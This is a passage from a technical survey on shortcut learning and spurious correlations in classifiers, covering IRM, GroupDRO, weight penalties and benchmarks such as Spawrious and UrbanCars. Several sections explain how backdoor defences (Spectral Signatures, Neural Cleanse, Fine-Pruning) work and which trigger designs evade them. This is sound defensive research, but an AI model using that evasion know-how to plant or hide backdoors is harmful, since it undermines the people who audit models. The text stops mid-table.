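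The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice IRM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(w × Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

In this version, Φ gives the model's prediction directly, and w is a single number that scales it. If scaling the prediction up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the penalty rises.

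IRM needs environment labels and a correlation that varies between environments. Two environments may not be enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with d_e dimensions of unstable features. In the linear case, IRM finds the right solution if there are more than d_e environments, and otherwise relies on unstable features. Real images could have very many such dimensions. For non-linear models, the paper proves that a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalised objective and still behave like ERM on test data that differ enough from the training environments.

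The non-linear theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. IRM did well on the digits with two environments, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that when several predictors are invariant, IRM selects the one that does best on the training environments, which may do worse than the rest in other environments.

IRM would treat an annotation habit as stable if it is equally common in every environment. It would also treat a trigger as stable if every example containing the trigger has the attacker's label, even if some environments contain more poisoned examples than others.

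### Training alongside a biased model

If researchers know the shortcut, they can build a model that uses nothing else. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train such a bias-only model first and keep it fixed while they train the main model. For each example, they multiply the two models' probabilities and rescale them to sum to one:

p̂ ∝ p × b

Here p comes from the main model and b from the bias-only model. Training minimises the loss of the combined prediction p̂, but only the main model runs at test time.

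Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody" and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 80% and the other two labels 10% each. If the main model still gives all three labels equal probability, the combined prediction is also 80%, 10% and 10%. Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to one minus that label's combined probability. This value is 0.2 if the correct label is contradiction and 0.9 if it is entailment. Without the bias-only model, it would be 0.67 in both cases. The main model therefore learns much less from examples that the shortcut explains than from the exceptions.

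The product is justified if the cue and the remaining information are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they are not, by adding one token that usually indicated the label and another that revealed when the first was random. The main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model whenever the first token was random. In those cases, it gave the class indicated by that token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. A variant that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example gave 34.5%.

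On established tests, their methods gained 12 points in answering questions about images and 9 points in answering questions about text with misleading sentences added. Both gains depended on knowing what the bias-only model should capture. The main model can still use a cue that nobody has identified or that the bias-only model cannot express.

### Penalising weights can suppress core features

Another approach penalises large weights on features that might be shortcuts. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines a linear model with known core features, unlisted core features and shortcuts. The unlisted core features cannot be distinguished from the shortcuts in this model, so a penalty applies to both.

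An L2 penalty can suppress an unlisted core feature and introduce reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the label equals the core feature plus noise, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with the core feature in training, and both features have a variance of one. Minimising squared error alone gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. Adding an L2 penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights changes these weights to 0.725 and 0.225.

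Hong and colleagues state that an L2 penalty never increases the shortcut's weight, but this calculation is a counterexample. One of their own experiments also goes against the claim, because L2 and two other penalties increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when it correlated with unlisted core features. They also show that an L1 penalty, which is based on the absolute size of the weights, can move all the weight from a core feature to a perfectly correlated shortcut.

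All the penalties Hong and colleagues tested worked in a linear model when the shortcut correlated only with known core features, which the model could use instead. In the same case, they did not work in a neural network. A fourth penalty, which is larger for features with a smaller estimated causal effect on the label, also worked in the harder synthetic cases. However, the researchers had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1, which identified the shortcut in advance.

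Results on real data also depended on the correlation. Moderate penalties worked on coloured digits, but on MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also made predictions worse. A fall in reliance on a shortcut therefore does not by itself show that a defence has preserved the core feature.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

Spectral Signatures, one of the defences that struggled with everyday objects as triggers, tries to remove poisoned examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data and extract its internal representation R(x) of each example. For each label, they subtract the mean representation and find v, the direction in which the representations vary most. Each example's outlier score is

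τ(x) = ((R(x) − mean) · v)²

The defence removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the assumed maximum number an attacker could have poisoned, and retrains the model from scratch.

The method assumes that the poisoned examples are well separated from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that it can tell them apart if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance within each set and ε is the poisoned share. That means a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24σ when 1% are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it suggests that rare poison is harder to find.

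In experiments on CIFAR-10, small marks on as few as 250 images could plant a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Filtering often removed all the poisoned images, but it did not work on raw pixels because it relies on the network's training to amplify the trigger's signal. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the same filter when training is spread across several data holders, on the idea that a trigger gives poisoned examples a shared, consistent feature. A trigger that changes from image to image may not create such a feature.

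With natural shortcuts, the filter could remove the wrong examples. If a network trained on Waterbirds represents mainly the background, the few waterbirds on land would be the outliers, and removing them would strengthen the shortcut.

Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger itself. For each possible label t, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to clean images:

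minimise over m and Δ: average of ℓ(f((1 − m) × x + m × Δ), t) + λ × Σ|m|

Here f is the model, Δ is a pattern, and m is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, Neural Cleanse flags that label as the attacker's target. The defender can then remove neurons that respond strongly to the reconstructed trigger, or retrain the model to ignore it.

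The search assumes that one small pattern works on many images. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes several triggers that don't fit this assumption. The Blended attack lays a faint picture over the whole image, WaNet bends the image slightly, and IAB makes a separate patch for each image, which doesn't work on other images. The search can also raise a false alarm, because a natural feature such as the tennis ball can produce its label with a small change to the image.

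Pruning removes parts of the network instead. In Fine-Pruning, the defender runs clean images through the model and measures how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds. They remove the least active filters one by one until accuracy on clean validation images falls below a set limit, then briefly train the remaining network on clean data. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found that neither pruning nor further training alone was enough against sophisticated attackers. Combining them cut the attack success rate to 0% in some cases and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

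This defence assumes that the backdoor depends on a few filters that clean images rarely activate. Dunnett and colleagues question that assumption. In measurements from a later pruning method, most filters responded to the trigger to some degree, and they did not form separate clean and backdoor clusters. A background shortcut fits the assumption even less well, because ordinary images routinely activate the filters that detect water or forest.

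### Assumptions and predicted failures

The last column of the table gives predictions that follow from the assumptions, not experimental results.

| Defence | Information required | Assumption | Shortcut predicted to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and GroupDRO | Group labels for the training data | The groups capture the cue, and every group has examples | A second cue without group labels, or a trigger with no exceptions |
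| Just Train Twice | Group labels for the tuning set | The first model learns the shortcut before the exceptions | A second cue that the first model does not use, or a rare trigger |
| Deep feature reweighting | A small group-balanced dataset | The network already represents the core feature | A simple cue that matches the label perfectly in training, or one left unbalanced in the retraining data |
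| Invariant risk minimisation | Environment labels | The cue's correlation with the label varies between environments | An annotation habit that is the same everywhere, or a trigger |
| Ensemble with a biased model | Enough knowledge of the cue to build a bias-only model | The bias-only model captures the cue, which is independent of the other information given the label | An unidentified cue, or one whose reliability depends on the rest of the input |
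| Weight penalties | A list of core features or estimates of causal effects | Known core features can replace the shortcut | A cue correlated with unlisted core features |
| Spectral Signatures | The training data and a limit on the poisoned share | Poisoned examples are separable in the network's representation | A trigger that varies between images, an everyday object, or a common background |
| Neural Cleanse | The trained model and clean examples | One small pattern triggers the backdoor on many images | A trigger that covers or bends the whole image, or varies between images |
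| Fine-Pruning | The trained model and clean examples | The backdoor depends on a few filters that clean images rarely activate | A trigger that uses many shared filters, or a common background |

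## How is a benchmark with many shortcut types built?

Testing the predictions in the table above requires data that contain several kinds of shortcut, with a record of where each one occurs. The benchmark's builders must decide where the shortcuts come from, how strongly each one predicts the label, how easily a network can learn it, and whether shortcuts occur singly or together. They also need a way to test a defence on a kind of shortcut that was not used to tune it.

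### Where the shortcuts come from

The most direct method is to inject a cue into existing data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls the results decoy datasets. They include digits with coloured patches and the watermarked photographs of ImageNet-W. The triggers in BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoor attacks and defences, are also injected cues. Researchers know exactly where an injected cue is and can remove it, but a coloured patch may be much easier to learn than the cues in real photographs.

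Compositing joins objects and backgrounds from different pictures, as in Waterbirds. UrbanCars adds a second cue by placing another object near the car. Because the parts of each picture are separate, researchers can change one without altering the rest. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used both datasets for this reason. They removed or replaced a single cue and traced how the change affected each layer of the classifier.

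An image generator can produce many images of any combination of object and cue, including combinations that are rare in nature. Some images may not match the full prompt, so someone has to check them.

Researchers can also find cues in the errors of existing models, as SpuriVerse does with vision-language models. Cues found this way have misled at least one model, though other models may rely on different ones.

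The last option is to use correlations already found in existing datasets, such as the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA. These are realistic but hard to control, and a correlation that looks spurious may not be. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which studies AI agents that learn from records of past tasks, checks each candidate correlation in two ways. Suppose a metal token on an X-ray predicts pneumonia only because some hospitals use tokens and also treat more pneumonia. The first check is statistical: among patients of the same hospital, the token should no longer predict the disease. The second is to edit the data to break the suspected connection, after which the token should also no longer predict the disease. The benchmark includes a correlation only if both checks indicate that it is spurious.

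*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a trade-off between datasets with cues that people can easily see and datasets with cues as complex as those in real data. A benchmark can avoid depending on one side of this trade-off by combining datasets from several sources, as SubpopBench does with images, text and medical records.

### How strongly each cue predicts the label

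The same survey sorts cues by strength. A perfect cue appears in every example of one class and in no other class. A semi-perfect cue appears in only one class, but not in all its examples. A soft cue, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, can also appear in other classes.

The strength chosen for a spurious correlation can favour one family of defences. GroupDRO cannot correct for a cue that perfectly predicts the label in the training data, but according to the survey, the same cue is an easy case for methods in which people mark the parts of an image that the model should ignore.

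Some benchmarks therefore let users adjust the strength of the spurious correlation. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) uses one of these, Spurious-Motif, to test methods for explaining a model's answers. Each version contains 18,000 graphs, or networks of connected points. Each graph joins a motif, which determines the label, to one of three bases, which should not matter. Each motif has a matching base, which appears with probability b, while each of the other two appears with probability (1 − b)/2. The training sets use b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The test set uses b = 1/3, so the base does not help predict the label. At b = 0.9, a rule that uses only the base is right 90% of the time in training and 33% in the test.

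Strengthening a spurious correlation can raise a model's score on test data with the same bias while lowering it on unbiased data. In an experiment with buses and trucks, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) strengthened the link between colour and label from 0.75 to 0.9. The score for trucks rose by 4.2% on test data with the same bias and fell by 21% on unbiased data. *SpurAudio* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sound classifiers that learn from a few examples. The stronger the link between a sound and its background noise, the more accuracy these classifiers lost when the background changed.

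The test set needs the same care, because one that keeps the original correlation can hide most of a defence's benefit. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares defences for medical diagnosis on three test distributions. On data with the original correlation, the defences improved on the baseline by 1 to 3 points. On balanced data, the gains ranged from 3% to about 10%.

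### How easy each cue is to learn

Two cues can be equally predictive and still differ in availability. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) devised a way to measure this difference. They train a network on data in which several cues each predict the label perfectly, then test it on images in which the cues disagree.

Suppose class 1 always contains a small red square, class 2 a medium green triangle and class 3 a large blue ellipse. The network's answer to a small blue triangle reveals which cue it uses: 1 means size, 2 means shape and 3 means colour. With K cues that each take L values, the score for cue k is

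acc_k = (1/L^K) × Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k]

The sum runs over every combination of cue values, X is an image with that combination, and i_k is the class that cue k indicates. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 1/L for every other cue.

Scimeca and colleagues tested three kinds of network on simple shapes with three classes. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour, and two of them scored 33.3% for every other cue, as the formula predicts. The third, a small ResNet, also made some use of size, less of shape and least of orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on size instead. In photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When the researchers removed ethnicity from the predictive cues, the networks relied most on gender.

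They also estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest ResNet that could memorise its labels with less than 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters could not memorise orientation. The estimates match the order in which the networks used the cues, so a benchmark builder could grade cues this way before testing any defence.

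An experiment with the small language model Qwen3-1.7B carried the idea over to text. The experimenters wrote passages that combined pairs of 37 features, such as language, code, lying and the presence of a random string. In one case they trained the model to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It had learned to classify by language. For features A and B, they measured how strongly its answers followed A over B, in log-odds, and found that a single number s for each feature predicted the result well:

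difference(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

This number is the feature's strength, and it works like a chess rating. Ratings calculated from the other pairs predicted which feature would win in a new pair 92.4% of the time when the experimenters trained the whole model, and 96.5% of the time when they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

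Strength also helped predict when a remedy would fail. The experimenters added training examples in which the two features disagreed in one direction, such as English code, and labelled them by the weaker feature. This corrected the model's answers on the opposite combination in 69% of pairs, but failed consistently when the gap in strength was large. A defence tested only on weak cues could therefore appear more general than it is.

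The ratings depend partly on how they are measured. Rankings from full training and from probes correlated at only 0.63, and ratings from pairs of features did not carry over straightforwardly to six features at once. AI agents did most of the coding. The experimenters expected at least one of their many conclusions to be wrong, but thought the overall picture was probably right.

Whether a shortcut is easy to learn also depends on how hard the core feature is by comparison. Delzer and Bender vary the complexity of both in their comparison of defences for images. A background that does little harm when a model must tell cats from lorries might do much more when the task is to tell two breeds of dog apart.

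### One cue or several at once

Real data often contain more than one cue, and some benchmarks, such as Biased MNIST, reproduce this by putting several cues into the same pictures of digits. The difficulty is that each two-valued cue doubles the number of groups, so k such cues give 2^k groups per class. Four cues give 16 groups per class, or 32 in total with two classes.

Most of these groups are almost empty if the cues are strong. Suppose each of four cues matches the label in 95% of images, independently of the others. The chance that none of the four matches the label is 0.05⁴, or 0.00000625. The table shows the expected counts for 8,000 training images, about the size of UrbanCars, with all classes combined.

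| Cues that point to the wrong label | Possible combinations | Expected images per combination | Expected images in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,516 | 6,516 |
| One | 4 | 343 | 1,372 |
| Two | 6 | 18 | 108 |
| Three | 4 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Four | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A dataset would need 160,000 images to contain, on average, one with all four cues reversed, and almost nine million to contain 56, the number of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. GroupDRO cannot use the empty groups, and reweighting would have to give the only image in a group thousands of times the weight of an ordinary image.

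Researchers can build the test set separately, with the same number of images in each group, even when the training groups differ in size. With 32 groups, 100 images per group gives a manageable total of 3,200.

Worst-group accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups grows, even for the same model. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group and each group has 100 test images, the lowest of four measured accuracies will average about 76% by chance alone, and the lowest of 32 will average about 72%. A low worst-group accuracy on a benchmark with many groups may therefore partly reflect the number of groups.

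A smaller design reverses one cue at a time, which takes k + 1 test conditions instead of 2^k. It measures reliance on each cue but can miss a model that fails only when two cues agree on the wrong answer.

### Spawrious, a generated benchmark

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, designed to have realistic pictures, detailed backgrounds and classes that resemble one another. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues filled in a template with the breed, fur colour, pose, place and time of day, and gave the resulting prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion. A second model captioned each picture, and they kept only pictures whose captions contained key words such as "dog". The benchmark covers two types of correlation and has 152,064 images, with 3,168 for each breed on each background in each type.

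In a one-to-one correlation, each breed has its own background. In the hard version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training environment and 87% in another are in the jungle. The rest are on a beach, a background that all four breeds share. In the test, every bulldog is on a mountain, where the training images showed dachshunds. If the two training environments are the same size, a rule that uses only the background scores about 94% in training and 0% in the test.

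A many-to-many correlation links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The two pairs swap backgrounds in the test images. A network that used only the background could identify the pair but not the breed, so it would be right just half the time in training. A network that used the background to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose between the two breeds could classify every training image correctly, but it would get every test image wrong.

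Each type has an easy, a medium and a hard version. Lynch and colleagues assigned the levels according to how well ERM did, and offered no theoretical reason for the differences. The order of difficulty depends on the network and how it is trained. With a small ResNet, ERM's accuracy on the easy, medium and hard many-to-many versions was 72.5%, 51.4% and 47.0%. With the larger ResNet50 it was 83.8%, 53.1% and 58.7%, so the medium version was harder than the hard one. When Roder and Schweighofer repeated the experiments with ResNet50 in 2026, ERM also did worse on the medium one-to-one version (80.8%) than on the hard one (87.9%).

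In 2023, no method reached 70% on the hard many-to-many version, though all of them scored 98% to 99% on images with the training correlation. The table shows those results alongside the later ones. All the trained methods used a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Accuracy in 2023 | Accuracy in 2026 | Worst group in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.7% | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| GroupDRO | 60.9% | 71.5% | 47.1% |
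| CORAL, which makes features look alike across environments | 68.0% | 74.0% | 49.8% |
| CausIRL, a related method | 68.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Deep feature reweighting | Not tested | 67.7% | 39.1% |
| Training with outlines of the dogs | Not tested | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Automated background swapping | Not tested | 85.7% | 64.3% |
| CLIP, without training on the task | Not tested | 92.8% | 79.9% |

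ERM scored higher in the 2026 experiments than any defence did in 2023. Its accuracy rose by 16 points between the two teams' experiments, whereas the best defence in 2023 had beaten it by only 10. A defence's score therefore means little without an ERM baseline from the same experiment. In 2026, GroupDRO and deep feature reweighting scored below that baseline.

The two trained methods that did best both separate the dog from its background. Automated background swapping learns this from 400 roughly marked images, then pastes dogs onto other backgrounds. Such methods don't need exceptions to the shortcut in the training data, but whoever uses them must know that the shortcut is in the background.

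Accuracy also depends on the pretrained network used. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports 81% test accuracy on Spawrious with DINO-v2 and 37% with MoCo-v3. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, does well on Spawrious because its training data contain many dogs. CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 31.5%.

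Roder and Schweighofer also generated a new benchmark, Spurious Vehicles, with four kinds of vehicle in four settings and many-to-many correlations. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for ERM, 4.8% for GroupDRO and 87.2% for background swapping. A benchmark's difficulty depends on more than the design of its correlation.

Researchers still use Spawrious, including Wang and Lu in November 2026, but all its cues are backgrounds, so for this report's purposes it covers one shortcut type. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) similarly criticises synthetic benchmarks in general for including few correlations and few tasks.

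### Holding out a shortcut type

To measure transfer, a benchmark has to keep some types away from the people who tune the defence. With three types, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Choose all the defence's settings on type A, including when to stop training.
2. Freeze those settings, and do the same for ERM.
3. Train on data with type B and on data with type C, and test each model once.
4. Compare each result with ERM and with an oracle, meaning the same network trained on data in which the cue does not predict the label.

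The result is the share of the gap between ERM and the oracle that the defence closes:

share closed = (defence − ERM) / (oracle − ERM)

The figures below are invented. To keep the example simple, neither ERM's score nor the oracle's varies by type, but in practice both need to be measured on each type.

| Shortcut type | ERM | Oracle | Defence | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, used for tuning | 60% | 90% | 84% | 0.8 |
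| B, held out | 60% | 90% | 66% | 0.2 |
| C, held out | 60% | 90% | 57% | −0.1 |

The defence looks excellent on type A, helps a little on B and does harm on C. An average over all three, 0.3, would hide both the success and the harm, so each type needs its own row. Repeating the procedure with B and then C as the tuning type would show whether A was simply a poor choice.

Lynch and colleagues chose settings on one version of each correlation type and reused them on the other two, so they did not tune on every version. This is a partial precedent because all the versions involved backgrounds.

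Freezing a method's settings does not always make a test held out. Background swapping was built for backgrounds, so a background test is not held out for it, even if its makers tuned it on other data. GroupDRO needs group labels, so if the researchers supply them for type B, they learn whether GroupDRO's settings carry over, but not whether it can handle a cue that nobody has identified.

Repeated runs are also needed to confirm small gains. The worst-group accuracy of background swapping on the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious had a standard deviation of 6.6 points over five runs. If ERM and the defence both varied that much over five runs each, the 6-point gain on type B would be 1.4 times its standard error. The share of the gap closed is even less stable when ERM is close to the oracle. With ERM at 88% and the oracle at 90%, a one-point change in the defence's accuracy changes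 the share by 0.5.

### Controls

One control condition has no shortcut, so the cue does not predict the label in training or testing. If worst-group accuracy is 60% with the shortcut and 63% without it, the cue explains little of the failure. Running the defence in this condition also shows how much it harms performance when there is no shortcut to correct.

CounterAnimals, a benchmark of animal photographs, attributed CLIP's errors mainly to backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) analysed the errors more closely and traced them to unusual viewpoints, changes in the animal's size and confusion between similar species. A defence against reliance on backgrounds would have done little to reduce those errors.

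The other control is to check that the training and test sets do not share an unlisted cue. In the face experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, the networks were perfectly accurate on images that kept the training correlations. Ethnicity, gender and age together did not account for this accuracy, which suggests that the networks had also found a cue nobody had labelled. Some cues are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies traces of metadata in vision models, such as which camera took a photograph. If one camera took most of the waterbird pictures in both sets, its traces could serve as a shortcut, like the photographer's signature in the earlier example.

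A simple test for unlisted cues is to cover the object with a fixed-size box, remove the listed cues, and train a classifier on what remains. If the classifier beats chance on the test set, the training and test sets share another cue. Taking the test images from different cameras or sources removes some of these shared cues, but it can introduce other differences, whose effect must then be measured with the no-shortcut condition.

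## Does removing one shortcut make a model rely on others?

Removing one shortcut can make a model less accurate on pictures where a different cue is misleading, sometimes by tens of percentage points. But it often makes the model more accurate in the hardest cases, where every cue is misleading. A defence can therefore look good or bad depending on which groups of pictures the researchers report.

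### Pictures with two planted cues

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with two spurious cues, because earlier tests had measured only one at a time. The dataset exposed problems in methods such as Learning from Failure, which uses a biased model to identify examples that are easy to fit. That model can rely on the more salient cue and ignore the other.

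Their own defence, DebiAN, trains two networks in turn, a splitter and a classifier. The splitter divides the images of each class into two sets so that the classifier's confidence in the right answer differs as much as possible between them. The classifier then gives more weight to the set on which it does worse. Because this alternation continues throughout training, the splitter can search for new cues as the classifier learns them.

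*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more realistic test called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a car in the centre and another object to its right, both pasted onto a background photograph. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country ones, such as trucks and vans. The backgrounds are also either urban, such as alleys and crosswalks, or country, such as forest and field roads. The other objects are divided the same way, with fire hydrants and stop signs among the urban ones and cows and horses among the country ones.

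In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 pictures in 8,000. The test set contains equal numbers of every combination.

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the pictures with both cues reversed, so Li and colleagues added three other scores. They start from in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, and measure how far accuracy falls below it:

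- Background gap = accuracy with only the background reversed − in-distribution accuracy
- Object gap = accuracy with only the object reversed − in-distribution accuracy
- Combined gap = accuracy with both reversed − in-distribution accuracy

The table gives a selection of the 2023 results, all with ResNet50. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Cues labelled in training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
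|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | None | 97.2% | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for one pass | None | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for two passes | None | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
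| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last-layer ensemble | None | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

GroupDRO reduced the gap for whichever cue had labels and widened the gap for the other. With labels for the object only, it classified about 64% of cars correctly when the background alone was reversed, compared with 82% for ERM. Deep feature reweighting and two other methods that use labels showed the same pattern. Labels for both cues solved this problem but lowered GroupDRO's in-distribution accuracy by six points.

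The methods that infer the shortcut from a partly trained model failed differently depending on how long that model had trained. After one pass through the data, the ordinary model's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and with the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice therefore corrected mainly for the background if its first model trained for one pass, and mainly for the object if it trained for two. EIIL, which also learns from an early model, switched in the same way. The same failure occurred in the earlier worked example, where the first model's errors revealed the background but did not reveal the photographer's signature.

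DebiAN was designed to avoid the timing problem, but it made almost no difference on UrbanCars, where its gaps were −14.9, −10.5 and −69.0. CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes part of one training picture into another, also did harm. It narrowed the object gap to −4.8 but tripled the background gap to −45.0.

However, every defence in the table narrowed the combined gap, including those that widened one of the other two gaps. A researcher who reported only the hardest group would therefore have seen only improvements.

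### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues found a second cue that nobody had planted. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet's training set have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory, but none in the validation set do. To test whether models use this cue, they built ImageNet-W by adding a similar transparent watermark to every validation picture.

Adding the watermark cut ResNet50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on carton pictures by 40 points, because there the watermark pointed to the right answer. Across the models tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. CLIP lost only 4 to 5 points, but its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points. At least one of the huge web datasets used to train versions of CLIP also contains watermarked cartons.

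Mistaking other objects for cartons explains only part of ResNet50's 25.4-point drop in accuracy on watermarked pictures, since the average probability it gave to the carton class rose by just 7.6 points. The watermark also cannot have hidden most of the objects, because retraining only the last layer with watermarked pictures reduced the drop to 5.8 points.

Li and colleagues then measured reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds together. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced the accuracy lost on stylised images from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the accuracy gain on watermarked cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. Training on altered backgrounds also raised that gain to 36 points. They count both results as cases where reliance on one shortcut grew as reliance on another shrank.

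This evidence is much weaker than that from UrbanCars. ImageNet's validation set has 50 carton pictures, so a six-point difference is only three pictures. Many of the other increases were also tiny. For example, watermark training increased the accuracy lost to mixed-up backgrounds from 5.19 to 5.34 points.

The change was larger for a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. When the researchers trained only its last layer on ImageNet, it lost 10.4 points from mixed-up backgrounds, compared with 5.4 for an ordinary model with the same architecture. But it did far better than the ordinary model on drawings and other artistic versions of objects. After the researchers trained the whole network on ImageNet, it lost only 4.4 points from mixed-up backgrounds.

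### Defences built for several shortcuts

The last-layer ensemble was the defence that Li and colleagues proposed. It requires a way to alter each cue, such as swapping the background, but no labels for the cues in individual pictures. The method trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered picture and one on the originals, all using the same internal features. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration d a picture x resembles. At test time, the method combines the outputs z_d of the last layers:

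output = Σ_d P(d | x) × z_d(x)

The ensemble keeps its layers separate because alterations can interfere with one another. Changing a picture's texture, for instance, can make its watermark stand out more. On ImageNet, the ensemble lost 6.2 points from the watermark, 61 from stylised images and 3.8 from mixed-up backgrounds. A single last layer trained on all the alterations lost 6.7, 66.8 and 5.1, so separate layers helped mainly with texture.

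The ensemble had the smallest combined gap in the 2023 comparison among methods without shortcut labels, but it can only address cues that someone has already listed. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need for such a list for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They first trained models on pictures with different combinations of background and watermark. When the cues changed, models trained with backgrounds did worst, those trained with watermarks did better, and those trained with both usually fell in between. Zhao and colleagues concluded that removing a weak shortcut may push a model towards a stronger one.

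MiMu trains two networks. The first has an extra penalty for confident mistakes, because reliance on shortcuts often comes with overconfidence. The second learns from the first one's outputs while the method randomly hides some of the positions it attends to, which makes it harder to depend on one fixed region. Another term keeps its attention on the remaining positions close to the first network's. Zhao and colleagues report better accuracy under changed conditions for both text and images. Random hiding seems better suited to a small watermark than to a background that fills most of the picture, although the other parts of the method may help with such backgrounds.

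The 2023 UrbanCars scores have mostly been superseded. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) rebuilt the dataset and tested a newer set of defences, though not the last-layer ensemble or MiMu. Some of these defences still reduced reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another, but not all did. ShortcutProbe uses held-out examples to find directions in the network's features that represent shortcuts, then retrains the last layer to avoid them. It kept all three gaps between −2.9 and −3.3 without any group labels. Sebra, which also needs no group labels for training, narrowed the background gap from −8.3 to −3.8 but widened the object gap from −10.1 to −14.8. Just Train Twice narrowed the background gap to −1.2 but widened the object gap to −16.4.

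### Why one group can lose while the worst group gains

Alavi explains these results with a simple linear model. Suppose a feature points to the right label with probability p. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of the label it points to by p/(1 − p). Alavi calls the logarithm of this factor the feature's salience:

s = log(p / (1 − p))

If the two classes are equally common and the features are independent once the label is known, the factors for different features multiply, so their saliences add. For pictures in which the core feature points to the right label, the classifier's margin is

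margin = s_core + (saliences of cues that match the label) − (saliences of reversed cues)

The classifier is right if the margin is positive. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, learns exactly this rule from unlimited data.

If a defence edits every training picture so that one cue matches the label only half the time, that cue's salience becomes log(0.5/0.5) = 0, and it adds nothing to the sum. A defence's coverage is the set of shortcuts that its training data or edits vary. Cues outside that set keep their salience.

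For example, suppose the core feature has a salience of 1, the background 2 and the object 2.5. In training, these features would predict the correct label about 73%, 88% and 92% of the time. The table shows the margin for each group under each choice of edits.

| Group | No edits | Object covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 1 + 2 + 2.5 = 5.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 1 |
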